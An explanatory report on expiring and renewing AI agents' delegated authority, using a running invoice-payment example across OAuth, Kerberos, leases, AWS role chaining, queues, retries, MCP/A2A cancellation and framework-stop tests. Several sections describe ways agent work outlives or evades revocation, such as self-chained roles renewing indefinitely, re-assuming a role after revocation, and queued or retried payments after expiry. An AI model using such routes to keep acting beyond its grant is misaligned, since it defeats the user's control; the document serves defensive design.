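Asking Mara to approve the work more often, so that the agent's authority doesn't go stale, can backfire. NIST warns that frequent requests can lead to reflexive clicking, and Surapani and colleagues add that tired people choose a broad "remember my approval" option. If Mara did so, she would have given the agent more authority than if the system had asked her less often.

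There is some evidence that people approve agents' requests without reviewing them carefully. Of the 16 AI agent users studied in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and thirteen said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of the prompts. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, interviewees and survey participants described giving up on reviewing information because of fatigue, time pressure or the amount of it. Repeated approval is therefore poor evidence that a person trusts the agent, and a system shouldn't use it as a reason to widen a grant.

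*When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examined eight production agents and found that a user's saved approval can still be used after the circumstances that justified it have changed, even when the system matches new requests to old approvals more precisely.

A narrower "Always Allow" may help. *Options, Not Clicks* tested ConLeash, a system that offers an "Always Allow" covering only later calls within a stated boundary. For Mara, this might mean payments of up to €500 to existing suppliers. Participants chose this bounded option in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% for an ordinary "Always Allow" that covered the whole tool. ConLeash then approved 41.9% of tool calls without asking again. The researchers recruited a small sample through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn, so these percentages may not hold for people in an accounts department. The boundary limits what the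 agent can do but not for how long, so the permission would still need an expiry time.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that consent to an agent's actions can't be static, because the same permission may carry different weight from one day to the next. It also describes asking people less often as a practical design direction. These aims conflict only if every check requires a person. If Mara had to approve each renewal of a one-minute credential, she would get about 60 prompts an hour. If the issuer renews it automatically while her grant is valid, she gets none, and a revocation still takes effect within a minute.

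Mara's time is better spent reviewing changes that a time limit can't catch, such as a new bank account for an old supplier. Surapani and colleagues recommend showing the person the exact operation and its details, and letting them approve, refuse, narrow or edit the request. Mara could then approve the twelve invoices once, at 09:00, and the system would contact her again only if an invoice changed or the planner needed to work past 10:00.

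## Renewal and re-delegation for work that outlasts one credential

Many jobs outlast a short credential, so the agent has to keep renewing it. If the planner's credentials last five minutes, the one it receives at 09:05 expires at 09:10, later than the credential it replaces. This doesn't break the monotonic limit, because the new credential derives from Mara's grant and not from the old credential. An issuer that compared each credential with its predecessor would have to refuse every renewal.

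Delegation complicates renewal. If the payment agent's credential derives from a planner credential that expires at 09:55, neither can last past 09:55, so the planner has to delegate again each time it renews. If the planner crashes at 09:52, the payment agent loses access at 09:55, even though Mara's grant lasts until 10:00. An issuer can avoid this by recording both grants, from Mara to the planner and from the planner to the payment agent, with an end time of 10:00. The payment agent can then renew its own credential, and the issuer checks that each new expiry time is no later than 10:00.

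### Refresh tokens

In OAuth, a program renews its access with a *refresh token*. It sends this token only to the authorisation server, which returns a new *access token*, the credential that the program presents to the payment system. The program and the server must both be running for this to work, but Mara doesn't need to be present.

The main OAuth standard sets no rule on how long a refresh token lasts. Watson (2026) proposes one in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, a draft that the IETF's OAuth working group has adopted. Under the draft, a refresh token only lets a program obtain access tokens within an existing authorisation, and doesn't grant or renew authorisation. Neither kind of token may expire later than that authorisation. The server also sends the program the length of time it may hold the refresh token without using it and the time left on the user's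 authorisation.

In Watson's example, a user authorises an application for ten days, and the server requires programs to exchange their refresh tokens at least every seven days.

| Day of the exchange | Program may hold the refresh token for | Authorisation left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 days | 10 days |
| 2 | 7 days | 8 days |
| 7 | 3 days | 3 days |

On day 7 the authorisation has three days left, so the refresh token lasts three days instead of seven. A program that left its first refresh token unused for eight days would receive an error and have to ask the user again, even though the authorisation had two days left.

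A server could instead let refresh tokens outlast the authorisation and check both end times at every exchange. Watson considers this a dangerous source of bugs in systems with complicated authorisation rules. If a programmer forgot to check the authorisation's end time in one place, the application would keep its access after the user's permission had ended.

An agent that loses contact with the server can keep using its current access token until that token expires. Losing the server's reply to a renewal request can cause more trouble if the server uses *rotation*, in which each exchange cancels the old refresh token and issues a new one. *Refresh tokens*, part of the documentation for the login server go-oidc-provider, explains that if a cancelled token is used again, the server treats it as stolen and invalidates every token in the series. Suppose the planner renews at 09:55 and the reply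 is lost. The planner still has only the cancelled token, so trying again would trigger that invalidation. Servers can reduce this risk by accepting the old token for a short grace period.

### Kerberos renewable tickets

A thief can use a stolen Kerberos ticket until it expires, so long-lived tickets are risky. A client could instead use short tickets and log in again for each one, but it would then need constant access to the user's long-term secret key. *The Kerberos Network Authentication Service (V5)* (Neuman, 2005) describes this as an even greater risk. Renewable tickets are a compromise. Each has an expiry time and a final "renew-till" time, after which the KDC will not renew it. Before the ticket expires, the client presents it to the KDC and receives one with a later expiry time and a new session key.

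The KDC sets the final date when it first issues the ticket, so the date limits the combined life of all the renewals, as Microsoft explains. If the planner's final date is 10:00, no number of renewals can extend the ticket past then. Microsoft's version also requires a fresh *authenticator*, a message that proves the client has the current session key, so a copied ticket isn't enough to obtain a renewal.

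When the KDC renews a ticket, it may check the ticket against a list of stolen tickets, but the standard doesn't require this. It copies every field unchanged except the session key and the end time. If the ticket contains a record of the planner's permissions from 09:00, the ticket issued at 09:55 will contain the same record, even if the company has since reduced those permissions.

Kerberos also requires a ticket to be renewed before it expires. If the planner is offline when its current ticket expires, the KDC won't renew that ticket, even if the final date is still half an hour away, and the planner has to log in again. An OAuth program can often get a new access token without another login, because its refresh token usually lasts longer than the access token.

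### Leases

Cary Gray and David Cheriton introduced *leases* in 1989 for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. A lease lets a computer rely on its copy for a short fixed period, during which the server won't change the file without that computer's agreement. If the computer crashes or the network fails, the server waits for the lease to run out and then makes the change. The two machines don't have to communicate for the lease to end, but their clocks have to run at nearly the same rate. A computer with a slow clock might go on using its copy after the server has changed the file.

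A lease therefore protects its holder as well as limiting it. If the payment system gave the planner a five-minute lease on Mara's twelve invoices, no other agent could start paying them during that time. If the planner crashed, another agent could take over within five minutes, without anyone having to confirm the crash. But Gray and Cheriton designed leases to keep copies of files consistent, so a server can renew one without checking whether a person still approves of the work.

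Some tools that manage passwords and keys attach leases to the credentials they issue. In *Revoke Lease for an AWS Assume Role Secret*, a post on the software company HashiCorp's forum, a user describes revoking a lease on temporary credentials for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The tool reported success, but the credentials still worked. This is only one user's report, but AWS issued and checked the credentials, so deleting the other tool's record of the lease would not by itself invalidate them.

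### Heartbeats

A *heartbeat* is a regular message showing that a program is still running. Open Sesame's *Delegation*, the documentation for a project that controls access to secrets such as passwords, describes grants with both a heartbeat interval and a time to live (TTL). The agent must renew its grant within each interval, and a missed heartbeat revokes it. The grant ends when the TTL expires, even if the agent has sent every heartbeat on time.

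Every grant in the chain needs a current heartbeat. Suppose the planner and the payment agent must each send one every 30 seconds, and the planner crashes just after sending one at 09:56. Its grant ends at 09:56:30, and the payment agent's grant ends with it. This is useful if someone has cancelled the planner and left a worker running, the situation that *DelegateGuard* tested, but it is a nuisance if the planner had already finished its part. A 31-second network fault would have the same effect, so the interval should be longer than the interruptions a company normally sees.

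Heartbeats, which Open Sesame describes as continuous verification that the agent is "still active and authorized", are better evidence that it is active than that it is authorized. An attacker who controls the payment agent can keep sending its heartbeats, and they will succeed without any action from Mara. The server therefore has to check that Mara's grant is still valid before it accepts each heartbeat.

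### A controller that keeps delegating

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* forbids open-ended delegation, but some agents run for months. The paper's solution is a controller that delegates the same capability again at intervals and leaves an audit record each time. If each delegation lasts an hour, an agent that runs for thirty days needs 720 of them.

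A series of finite delegations can continue indefinitely. A controller with a simple timer could renew an agent's authority for years while following the rule that every delegation must expire. If Mara delegates to the controller until 10:00, the architecture's check of every link will block the agent after 10:00, however recently the controller renewed the agent's authority. If the controller is the root, no grant above it can expire, so the series continues until the controller's own policy ends it. The paper doesn't set a limit on the whole series. An investigator could see from an audit record that the controller had renewed the authority 720 times, but the record wouldn't prevent the next renewal.

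### AgentBound's standing delegation

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes AgentBound, a framework that puts an end date on a whole series of runs. It is meant for agents that run on a schedule, with no user present to approve the start of each run. The owner signs a *standing delegation*, which names the agent and sets its maximum permissions, how often it runs, and a hard expiry date. The standing delegation only lets AgentBound's engine create a short-lived *task delegation* for each run, and can't authorise any action directly.

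Suppose Mara wants the planner to pay approved invoices every weekday morning until the end of the quarter. At 09:00 each day, AgentBound would:

1. check that the standing delegation is still active
2. fetch the current version of Mara's *constitution*, a signed set of rules about how the agent should behave
3. create a task delegation with its own identifier, a narrower scope and a short expiry, perhaps 10:00
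4. include a hash of the constitution in the task delegation, so that an auditor can tell which rules applied

If Mara lowers the payment cap from €20,000 to €5,000 on Tuesday afternoon, Wednesday's run will use the new cap without her authorising the agent again. This is an improvement on Kerberos, which copies the old fields into each new ticket. If AgentBound can't fetch the constitution on Wednesday morning, it should skip the run instead of using Tuesday's rules.

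It is less clear what happens if Mara changes the cap at 09:30, during a run. The task delegation contains a fixed reference to the 09:00 version of the constitution, but AgentBound's engine also looks up the active constitution whenever the agent proposes an action. An implementer has to decide which version takes priority. If the change makes the rule stricter, the current version is the safer choice.

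Kaul and colleagues have published a design for a benchmark but no results, so there is no evidence yet of how well AgentBound works.

### Whether the long grant is now the weak point

Dividing authority into a long grant and short credentials still leaves a long grant that someone could steal. A thief who copies one of the planner's task credentials can use it for at most an hour, whereas one who can use the standing delegation may get a new credential every weekday until the end of the quarter. A stolen refresh token that lasts ten days may likewise give a thief new credentials until it expires. On this view, short credentials only move the risk to the long grant, which people may watch less closely.

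The usual reply is that a refresh token or standing delegation can't itself pay an invoice, so a thief must keep asking the issuer for new credentials, and the issuer can refuse any request. Suppose a thief gets into the system on the first day of the quarter and Mara finds out ten working days later. With a three-month credential that the payment system verifies offline, the thief can keep paying invoices for the rest of the quarter. If Mara can revoke a standing delegation instead, the thief's access ends when that day's credential expires, at the latest.

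This is a good answer, but the thief has the same ten days in both cases. The chance to refuse helps only once somebody has a reason to refuse, and only if the issuer checks a record that can change. An issuer that checks only the signature and end date on the long grant will keep renewing for the thief after Mara has revoked the grant.

Long grants are also easier to protect than the credentials an agent uses every few seconds. The planner reads invoices, which might contain hostile instructions, so a separate program should hold the long grant if possible. This could be a small service that only requests credentials, though it would become an attractive target too. Kaul and colleagues' security argument depends on attackers never getting the signing keys of the owner or of AgentBound's enforcement service. An attacker with those keys could approve renewals as well as request them.

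### When each renewal starts a new clock

Renewal can defeat the monotonic limit if the server can renew a child credential without checking its parent. Suppose the planner delegates to the payment agent at 09:50 and the server gives the payment agent its own refresh token, valid for a day. The first access token expires correctly at 10:00. At 10:01 the payment agent exchanges its refresh token for another access token, which lasts until 11:01. The server checked the expiry time against the parent credential when the planner delegated, but not when it issued the new token. Watson's rule would prevent this, provided the server treats Mara's grant, not a separate approval of the payment agent, as the authorisation.

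Each delegation can also start a new time limit, as AWS's rules for temporary access show. In AWS, a *role* is a set of permissions that a user or program can take on, or "assume", for a limited session. A program that has assumed one role can use that session to assume another, which AWS calls *role chaining*.

AWS's *Methods to assume a role* limits a chained session to one hour. *AssumeRole*, the reference page for the operation that starts a session, gives the same limit and adds that sessions last one hour by default and at least 15 minutes. These durations are fixed, and AWS doesn't describe them as depending on the time left in the caller's own session. Unless AWS enforces a limit that it doesn't document there, a planner whose session ends at 10:00 could assume a second role at 09:59 and use it until 10:59. At 09:50, even an honest planner couldn't request a session that ends by 10:00,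 because the shortest one available runs until 10:05.

A program can even chain a role to itself, if the role's settings allow the role to assume itself. It could then presumably start a new one-hour session shortly before each old one ended, and so keep working indefinitely despite the limit.

When people switch roles in AWS's web console, their new session lasts for the role's maximum or the time left in their original session, whichever is shorter. In AWS's example, someone who has used ten hours of a twelve-hour console session switches to a role with a five-hour maximum and gets a two-hour session. AWS therefore applies the monotonic limit to console users, but its documented rule for chained programs is a fixed cap.

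The fixed cap may be reasonable, because a role's permissions belong to the role and the caller only needs permission to assume it. This makes AWS closer to the chain model for certificates, in which the parent has to be valid only when it issues the child. Mara's company would be wrong to assume that time limits shrink along a chain of roles. AWS can carry a "source identity" through the whole chain, so the company could use the logs to trace the payments back to Mara, but this label doesn't affect when a session ends.

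The company can add the missing deadline itself. AWS evaluates the permissions behind temporary credentials at every request, as AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains. A rule in the role's permissions that denied payments after 10:00 would therefore apply to every session, including one that began at 09:59. It would also block payments by everyone else who uses the role. To limit only the planner's delegation, the caller can put the rule in a *session policy* when requesting the credentials. A session policy can narrow a session's permissions but not widen them. A dishonest planner could leave out this policy, so the company should have a trusted service request the credentials.

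Long jobs can run into the one-hour cap on a session. GitLab's *Limit UploadARN session duration to 1 hour*, a proposed code change, describes jobs with timeouts of more than an hour that failed to upload their files. The software had requested a session as long as the job's timeout, and AWS refuses a request over the limit instead of shortening it. The fix was to request no more than an hour.

### Stopping an agent that can renew

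An agent's ability to renew its credentials also affects how a company should revoke its access. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that blocks all of a role's sessions that began before a cutoff, set about 30 seconds after the button is pressed so the change has time to spread. Sessions that begin after the cutoff are unaffected. If Mara's company pressed the button because an attacker had taken over the planner, the planner could assume the role again a minute later and continue.

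The company has to remove the planner's permission to assume the role first, and then block its existing sessions. If it blocks the sessions first, the planner can start a new one that the block doesn't cover before the permission is removed. The block also applies to only one role, so if the planner has already used chaining to get a session under another role, the company has to block that role too.

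AWS advises administrators who remove a user's access to leave the blocking rule in place for at least 12 hours, because any session that hasn't expired will start working again if they delete the rule earlier.

### A request for more time at 09:58

Suppose the payment agent's credential expires at 09:59, and at 09:58 the agent asks the issuer for another five minutes. The issuer can renew safely if it has a fixed outer deadline, a link from the payment agent's grant back to Mara's root grant, and an up-to-date record of whether each grant in between is still in force.

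The deadline determines how long the new credential can last. If *T* is the normal lifetime and *D* is the end of Mara's grant, then

new expiry = min(current time + *T*, *D*)

which here is the earlier of 10:03 and 10:00. The payment agent gets a credential that expires at 10:00. Any earlier end to a grant further down the chain would replace *D*. No number of renewals can change the result, because *D* is a fixed time on the clock and doesn't move when the issuer creates a credential.

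The issuer uses the link to the root grant to find which *D* applies. Without the link, it could confirm only that the payment agent was a valid client requesting its usual five minutes, and it would issue a credential valid until 10:03. The issuer also checks each grant for changes since the last renewal.

| Situation at 09:58 | What the issuer should do |
|---|---|
| All grants are in force | Issue a credential until 10:00 |
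| Mara revoked her grant at 09:57 | Refuse |
| Mara's grant stands, but a security team ended the planner's at 09:56 | Refuse, unless Mara has authorised the payment agent separately |
| The issuer can't reach the record of grants | Refuse for now, and let the current credential run out at 09:59 |
| The payment agent asks for time until 10:30 | Issue a credential until 10:00 and refer the rest to Mara |

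The payment agent loses at most one minute of Mara's grant because of the refusal during an outage. If it had requested renewal at 09:56, it would have had three minutes to retry before its credential expired. So agents should renew well before expiry, especially under a system such as Kerberos that doesn't renew expired tickets.

In the last case, the payment agent needs a new decision, because no renewal can take it past 10:00. The planner can't make that decision because its own authority also ends at 10:00. Mara's prompt should show the unpaid invoices, the total amount, and the proposed end time. Suppose two of the payment agent's four invoices are left at 09:59, and she agrees to allow payments until 10:15. She could extend the planner's grant, but the planner would then have to delegate again, and it would keep authority over all twelve invoices for another 15 minutes. Authorising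 the payment agent directly, for those two invoices only, is safer. The issuer should record this as a new root grant with its own deadline, so nobody later mistakes it for a routine renewal.

If Mara doesn't reply until 10:04, the payment agent has to stop at 10:00 and wait. Her approval then starts a grant at 10:04 and shouldn't cover anything the agent did between 10:00 and 10:04. Under Watson's draft, the server can't accept an expired refresh token even if the user has since renewed the authorisation, so the agent would also need new credentials. Watson suggests that a program warn the user when its access is about to end. If the payment agent could tell at 09:50 that ten minutes wouldn't be enough, it should have asked Mara then.

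## How queued, scheduled and retried jobs outlast their authorisation

When the payment agent requests a credential renewal at 09:58, the issuer can refuse, but the payment job that the agent queued at 09:55 may never request one. The job waits until a worker takes it, and an ordinary queue doesn't check whether Mara's grant has expired.

### Four moments in one payment

A system could check Mara's authority at four points during a delayed payment. If the queue is busy, the worker might reach the job four minutes after the grant has ended.

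| Moment | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Request accepted | 09:55:00 | A gateway accepts the payment agent's request |
| Job queued | 09:55:01 | The gateway stores the job on the queue |
| Job started | 10:04:00 | A worker takes the job |
| Effect committed | 10:04:03 | The payment system sends the transfer and can no longer stop it |

The last row is the *commit point*, after which the effect goes ahead without another authorisation decision. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a study of the software used to build agents, gives the examples of handing an email off for delivery and sending the request that captures a payment.

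The gateway typically checks the agent's credential when it accepts the request. The queue checks, at most, whether the sender may add messages. When the worker runs the job, the payment system checks whatever credential the worker presents, which may have nothing to do with Mara. In that case, Mara's grant was checked only at 09:55:00, nine minutes before the money left. Checking the grant again when the worker starts at 10:04:00 would catch the problem here, but a worker that started at 09:59:59 could pass that check and still commit the payment at 10:00:02.

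An agent may create a delayed job without requesting one. Under *Tasks*, an extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server can answer a tool call with a *task*, a record of unfinished work that the agent checks on later. The agent declares that it can handle tasks, and the server decides for each call whether to create one. In the experimental version from November 2025, *Tasks* (2025), the requester added the task. The MCP proposal for the new extension calls that version a stopgap. The server must now store the task durably before it replies, so the job no longer depends on the agent that made the call, and the payment would still go out if the payment agent crashed at 09:56.

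The queue's settings determine how long a job can wait. Suppose the queue keeps unread messages for four days and its workers fail on Friday at 09:55. If someone restarts them on Monday at 09:00, Mara's payment will still be waiting, three days after her grant ended. The four-day setting limits storage time and is unrelated to anyone's authority. Some queues let the sender put an expiry time on each message. An expiry of 10:00 would remove the job if no worker had taken it by then, but it wouldn't stop a worker that had taken it at 09:59. Mara might also assume the supplier had received the money unless the queue reported the deletion.

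### How work survives its grant

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* uses the word "carrier" for anything that can preserve or exercise authority after the program that started the work has gone. Its examples include credentials, queue records, timers, webhooks, reservations and retry records. Whether an expiry time stops the work depends on the carrier.

**A credential in the job record.** The job may contain the payment agent's credential, which the worker presents when it makes the payment. If the job runs at 10:04, the payment system refuses the request because the credential expired at 10:00. But a job with several steps can fail partway through. If the worker pays the supplier at 09:59:58 and tries to mark the invoice as paid at 10:00:01, the second request fails. The invoice still looks unpaid, and somebody may pay it again. Anyone who can read the queue can copy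 the credential and may be able to use it until 10:00. If the record contains a refresh token instead, the worker can obtain new credentials, and the job will stop only if the issuer checks Mara's grant at each renewal.

One worker may handle jobs for hundreds of agents, so developers often give it a permanent service account of its own. That account still works after Mara's grant expires or is revoked, so the payment goes through at 10:04. This is convenient because jobs never fail from an expired credential, but for the same reason the problem can go unnoticed.

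If the planner's grant ends at 10:00, the planner might still set a timer at 09:40 to pay a late invoice at 16:00. If the scheduler checks the planner's authority only when it creates the timer and runs the job under its own account, the payment goes ahead six hours after the grant has ended. A daily timer would keep making payments until someone deleted it.

A *webhook* is a web address that one service calls to notify another of an event. In A2A, an agent can register one to receive updates on a task it has given to another agent. The A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the registration to last until the task finishes or somebody deletes it, so a slow task can keep the registration active after ten. The update only reports progress, but a company might write a program that makes the next payment whenever a "completed" message arrives. Ghumare's guide *A2A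 v1.0* (2026) advises senders to retry failed deliveries, and receivers to expect duplicates and check that they created the task. That check confirms where the task came from, but not whether Mara's grant is still valid, so the program has to check the grant separately before it pays.

Card payments often happen in two steps: the provider first reserves the money and later captures it. Suppose the worker reserves €500 at 09:55 and the capture is due at 10:20. If the capture needs a valid credential from Mara's chain, expiry at 10:00 stops the payment midway, and the €500 stays on hold until the reservation lapses or someone releases it. If the provider captures the money automatically, expiry has no effect. Khan recommends a separate decision for each externally visible step, with human approval required for the irreversible one. But refusing the capture doesn't release the reservation,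 so the company also needs authority to release it after 10:00.

**A sub-agent's own queue.** The payment agent may pass a foreign invoice to a currency agent run by another company, which puts the work on its own queue. As Ghumare explains, A2A gives the caller a task ID and a series of states, but no access to the other agent's tools, memory or plan. The payment agent therefore can't list or delete the jobs that the currency agent has created. Expiry stops those jobs only if the currency agent's workers present a credential from Mara's delegation chain to a system that checks it. If they use their own accounts, the jobs can still run after the payment agent's credential expires.

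### A payment that keeps failing

Retries prolong a job even when the queue is empty. Suppose a worker picks up Mara's payment job immediately, at 09:55, but the payment system doesn't respond. The worker waits one minute before trying again and doubles the wait after each failure. Engineers use this method, called *exponential backoff*, to avoid overloading a service that is recovering.

| Attempt | Wait before it | Time | Mara's grant |
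|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 09:55 | In force |
| Retry 1 | 1 minute | 09:56 | In force |
| Retry 2 | 2 minutes | 09:58 | In force |
| Retry 3 | 4 minutes | 10:02 | Ended |
| Retry 4 | 8 minutes | 10:10 | Ended |
| Retry 5 | 16 minutes | 10:26 | Ended |

Retry *k* happens 2ᵏ − 1 minutes after the first attempt, so the fifth comes after 31 minutes. Three of the five retries fall after the grant has ended. For all five to fall within it, the first attempt would have to happen before 09:29. The times in the table are for attempts that fail instantly. If the worker waits 30 seconds for a reply to each attempt before starting the next delay, the last retry moves to 10:28:30.

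If the worker uses the payment agent's credential, the payment system refuses the third retry. The worker should treat the refusal as permanent, because the credential will still be expired at 10:10, and report the unpaid invoice to Mara. If the worker uses its own account, any of the last three retries can make the payment.

### When the reply goes missing

A worker that gets no reply can't distinguish a failed payment from a successful one, so it may repeat a payment that succeeded. If each payment is for €500 and every confirmation is lost, the six attempts send the supplier €3,000, half of it after Mara's grant has ended.

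Long tasks make missing replies more likely. According to Ghumare, a caller that sends a message to another agent under A2A 1.0 waits by default until the task finishes or needs input. If the task takes twenty minutes, a gateway may close the connection first, and the caller gets a timeout while the other agent is still working. If the caller then sends the same request as a new message without the first task's ID, the other agent may start a second task.

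The usual remedy is an idempotency key, which CapLease also uses. With a key, the six attempts can produce only one payment.

The key doesn't determine when that payment happens. If the first three attempts never reached the payment system, the retry at 10:02 is the first request the system receives with that key, so it pays. The supplier gets the right amount once, but two minutes after Mara's authority ended. Preventing the late payment requires an expiry check as well as the key.

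It would be better for the payment system to confirm the worker's identity and look up the payment's key before checking the expiry time. Suppose the system paid at 09:55, the reply was lost, and the worker retries at 10:02 with an expired credential. If the system checks the expiry time first, it refuses, and the worker still has no record that the supplier was paid. If the worker then records the payment as failed, someone may create a new payment the next day with a new key. If the system looks up the key first and finds a completed payment, it can return the result without paying again. If it finds none, it should check the grant and refuse. Alternatively, the worker could check the payment records using a separate read permission that expires later.

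Keys also depend on someone choosing them well. Khan compares three methods:

- The developer can name the effect, for example by using the invoice number. The key then stays the same however often the software repeats the step.
- The software can compute the key from the inputs of the call. This works if a retry repeats the inputs exactly, but an agent that rewords the payment note before trying again would produce a different key.
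- The software can use the identifier that the agent framework gives each tool call. Some frameworks may create a new identifier when they repeat a step, in which case the key no longer identifies the repeat.

A key that is too broad can block a legitimate payment. If the company pays one invoice in two instalments and uses only the invoice number as the key, the payment system will treat the second instalment as a duplicate, though somebody will probably notice that it is missing. The payment system must also store each key for longer than the worker keeps retrying. If it deleted keys after 20 minutes, it would treat the retry at 10:26 as a new payment.

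### Cancelling a task through MCP or A2A

The payment agent could try to cancel an unfinished task before Mara's grant ends. MCP and A2A both define a cancellation request, but a successful reply doesn't guarantee that the work has stopped.

The `ttlMs` field of an MCP task sets how many milliseconds after the task's creation the server may discard it. The Model Context Protocol library for C# calls this a "retention duration". The server can change the value while the task is running, or set no limit. The extension doesn't require the server to stop the underlying work when the time runs out, though the field could easily be mistaken for a deadline. If the server creates Mara's payment task at 09:55 with a TTL of one hour, the payment could still go out at 10:04. If the work takes until 11:00, the server may already have deleted the record, and an agent that asks about the payment will learn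 only that the task doesn't exist.

Under the Model Context Protocol extension, an agent cancels a task by sending a request that the server must acknowledge. But the server "is not obligated to actually stop the work", and the task may still finish normally. The agent may delete its record of the task as soon as it has sent the request. An agent that follows these rules could cancel a payment at 09:59, delete its record, and never learn that the payment went out five minutes later.

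The extension also lets servers treat the task's ID as a bearer token for the stored task. A task may pause to request more input. If the server checks only the ID, the payment agent could supply that input at 10:03, after its credential has expired, and the work would continue. A server that handles payments should check the grant again before it accepts the input.

Cancellation in A2A is similarly limited. The A2A Protocol specification tells the server to attempt a cancellation, but "success is not guaranteed" because the task may have finished or reached a stage that the server can't cancel. The server returns the task's updated state, which gives the caller more information than MCP's empty acknowledgement. But a job that the task has already sent elsewhere may continue even if the task's state is "cancelled". According to *Method*, Google Cloud's reference page for its version of the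 request, the caller should expect no further updates on the task if the agent supports cancellation. The caller could then miss a payment made after the cancellation unless it checked with the payment system.

These promises are weak partly because stronger ones would be false. A server can't recall a transfer that a bank has already accepted, so it can't truthfully promise to stop in every case. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* makes this argument and warns against treating an acknowledgement as proof that work has stopped. In its main example, a controller receives a successful cancellation, revokes the token that started the work, and confirms that the local program has exited. All three signals are accurate, but none of them covers the queue, where a remote worker then picks up a waiting message and uses it to complete a reservation.

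### Testing whether agent frameworks stop

Developers often build agents with a *framework*, a library that runs the model, calls the tools and tracks the steps. Most frameworks let developers pause a run for a person's approval, cancel it or set a timeout. Khan tested whether these controls prevent actions in the outside world, as their names suggest. The study covered LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK, CrewAI and LangGraph.js, a JavaScript version of LangGraph.

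Each test was a small program with no language model. A tool added a line to a log at the point where a real action, such as sending an email or a payment, would become final. Khan decided in advance what would count as a failure, then compared the log with the time of the pause, cancellation or timeout. In the cancellation test, for example, Khan cancelled the run while a tool was still working. The test failed if the log entry appeared after the framework had reported the cancellation. The results were the same in at least three separate computing environments.

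| Framework | Parallel action runs during an approval pause | Earlier action repeats after the pause | Action happens after cancellation | Action happens after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval step before an action | Not tested | Yes | Yes, but it reports the timeout only afterwards |
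| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All six frameworks failed the cancellation test in at least one configuration. The five Python frameworks failed when a tool ran on a separate *thread*, a part of the program that runs independently and that the framework couldn't interrupt. In LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI Agents SDK, Khan also tried a tool written so that Python could interrupt it, and cancellation worked in all three. A developer who rewrites a payment tool in a different style could therefore lose, without warning, the ability to cancel it. In LangGraph.js, cancellation failed even when the tool was written in the interruptible style.

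The timeout results show that frameworks can avoid some of these problems. OpenAI Agents SDK doesn't allow its built-in timeout on a tool it can't interrupt, so the developer finds out about the limitation before the agent runs. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in timeout for a whole run, so Khan used a time limit in the surrounding program.

LangGraph and its JavaScript version repeated an action because they restart the current step after a pause. If a step pays an invoice and then asks Mara to approve the next one, her approval makes the step start over and pay the first invoice again. An idempotency key would prevent the duplicate payment. The three frameworks that passed this test keep a record of completed work.

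### How often the approval pause fails

The approval failure happens when an agent starts two actions in parallel. Suppose the planner asks Mara to approve one payment while another branch of the same step pays a second supplier. The pause stops only the first branch, so if Mara then rejects the whole plan, the second supplier has already been paid. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through LangGraph to find out which actions a pause fails to stop. All 577 actions that shared a step with the pause went ahead. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps or the 363 actions after the approval point did.

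Khan then added live language models. A run counted as a failure if the model requested a risky action alongside a harmless one and LangGraph ran the risky action while another branch waited for approval.

| Model | Failures in 300 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 | 9% |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0% |

That makes 215 failures in 1,200 runs. The risky action went ahead in every run where the model requested the two actions together. This was almost inevitable, because Khan's workflow put the risky action on a branch that the pause didn't cover. The rates therefore mainly measure how often each model requests actions together, on three tasks Khan chose because they tend to produce such requests. With GPT-4o, LlamaIndex Workflows failed in 121 of 300 runs and LangGraph.js in 143.

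Ordinary tasks seem to cause the problem less often. Khan examined 431 tool-using turns by GPT-4o and Claude on a customer-service benchmark. Of these, 71 included a request for an action that would need approval, and none of the 71 also included a harmless lookup. Nine of GPT-4o's 52 such turns included requests for two or more of these actions, which could be worse because approving one doesn't hold back the others. Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures, including six of repeated work and two of work that continued after cancellation. None described an action that went ahead while a person was still deciding. People may not notice such cases, so the reports can't show how common they are.

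A more reliable job system fixes only part of this problem. Khan ran similar tests on Temporal, which records each completed step so that a workflow can resume after a crash. Temporal didn't repeat a completed action, but a tool that sent no heartbeats still acted after cancellation, and another tool acted after its deadline. A tool that sent heartbeats received the cancellation and stopped. Temporal's documentation describes this behaviour, so developers can plan for it.

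### What SoundGate repairs

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program from which a tool must get permission before each outside action. If an action needs a person's approval, SoundGate holds it until the person decides, and refuses it permanently if they reject it. It also refuses any action it has already released in the same run, and any action from a cancelled run. The framework can still lose control of a thread, but SoundGate will refuse the thread's request.

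SoundGate blocked every failure Khan had found in the six frameworks. In the live tests, failures fell from 215 to 0 in the same 1,200 runs. Khan also used twenty customer-service conversations to test whether SoundGate interfered with legitimate work. It released all twenty changes the agent tried to make, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds. Connecting a tool to SoundGate took 22 lines of code in Python and 42 in JavaScript.

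The protection covers only tools set up to request permission from SoundGate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, its actions bypass SoundGate unless the company also configures the operating system to block the tool's other network connections. Khan tested two ways of blocking those connections on Linux. Khan designed both the repair and the tests, so an independent trial would be useful.

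Like *DelegateGuard*, SoundGate has no rule for a grant that expires, so it would not stop Mara's payment at 10:04 without further work. Khan tested a timer that rejected any action not approved within half a second, and a company could use a similar timer to cancel the run at 10:00. As with *DelegateGuard*, checking the grant's expiry time before each release would be safer than relying on a timer.

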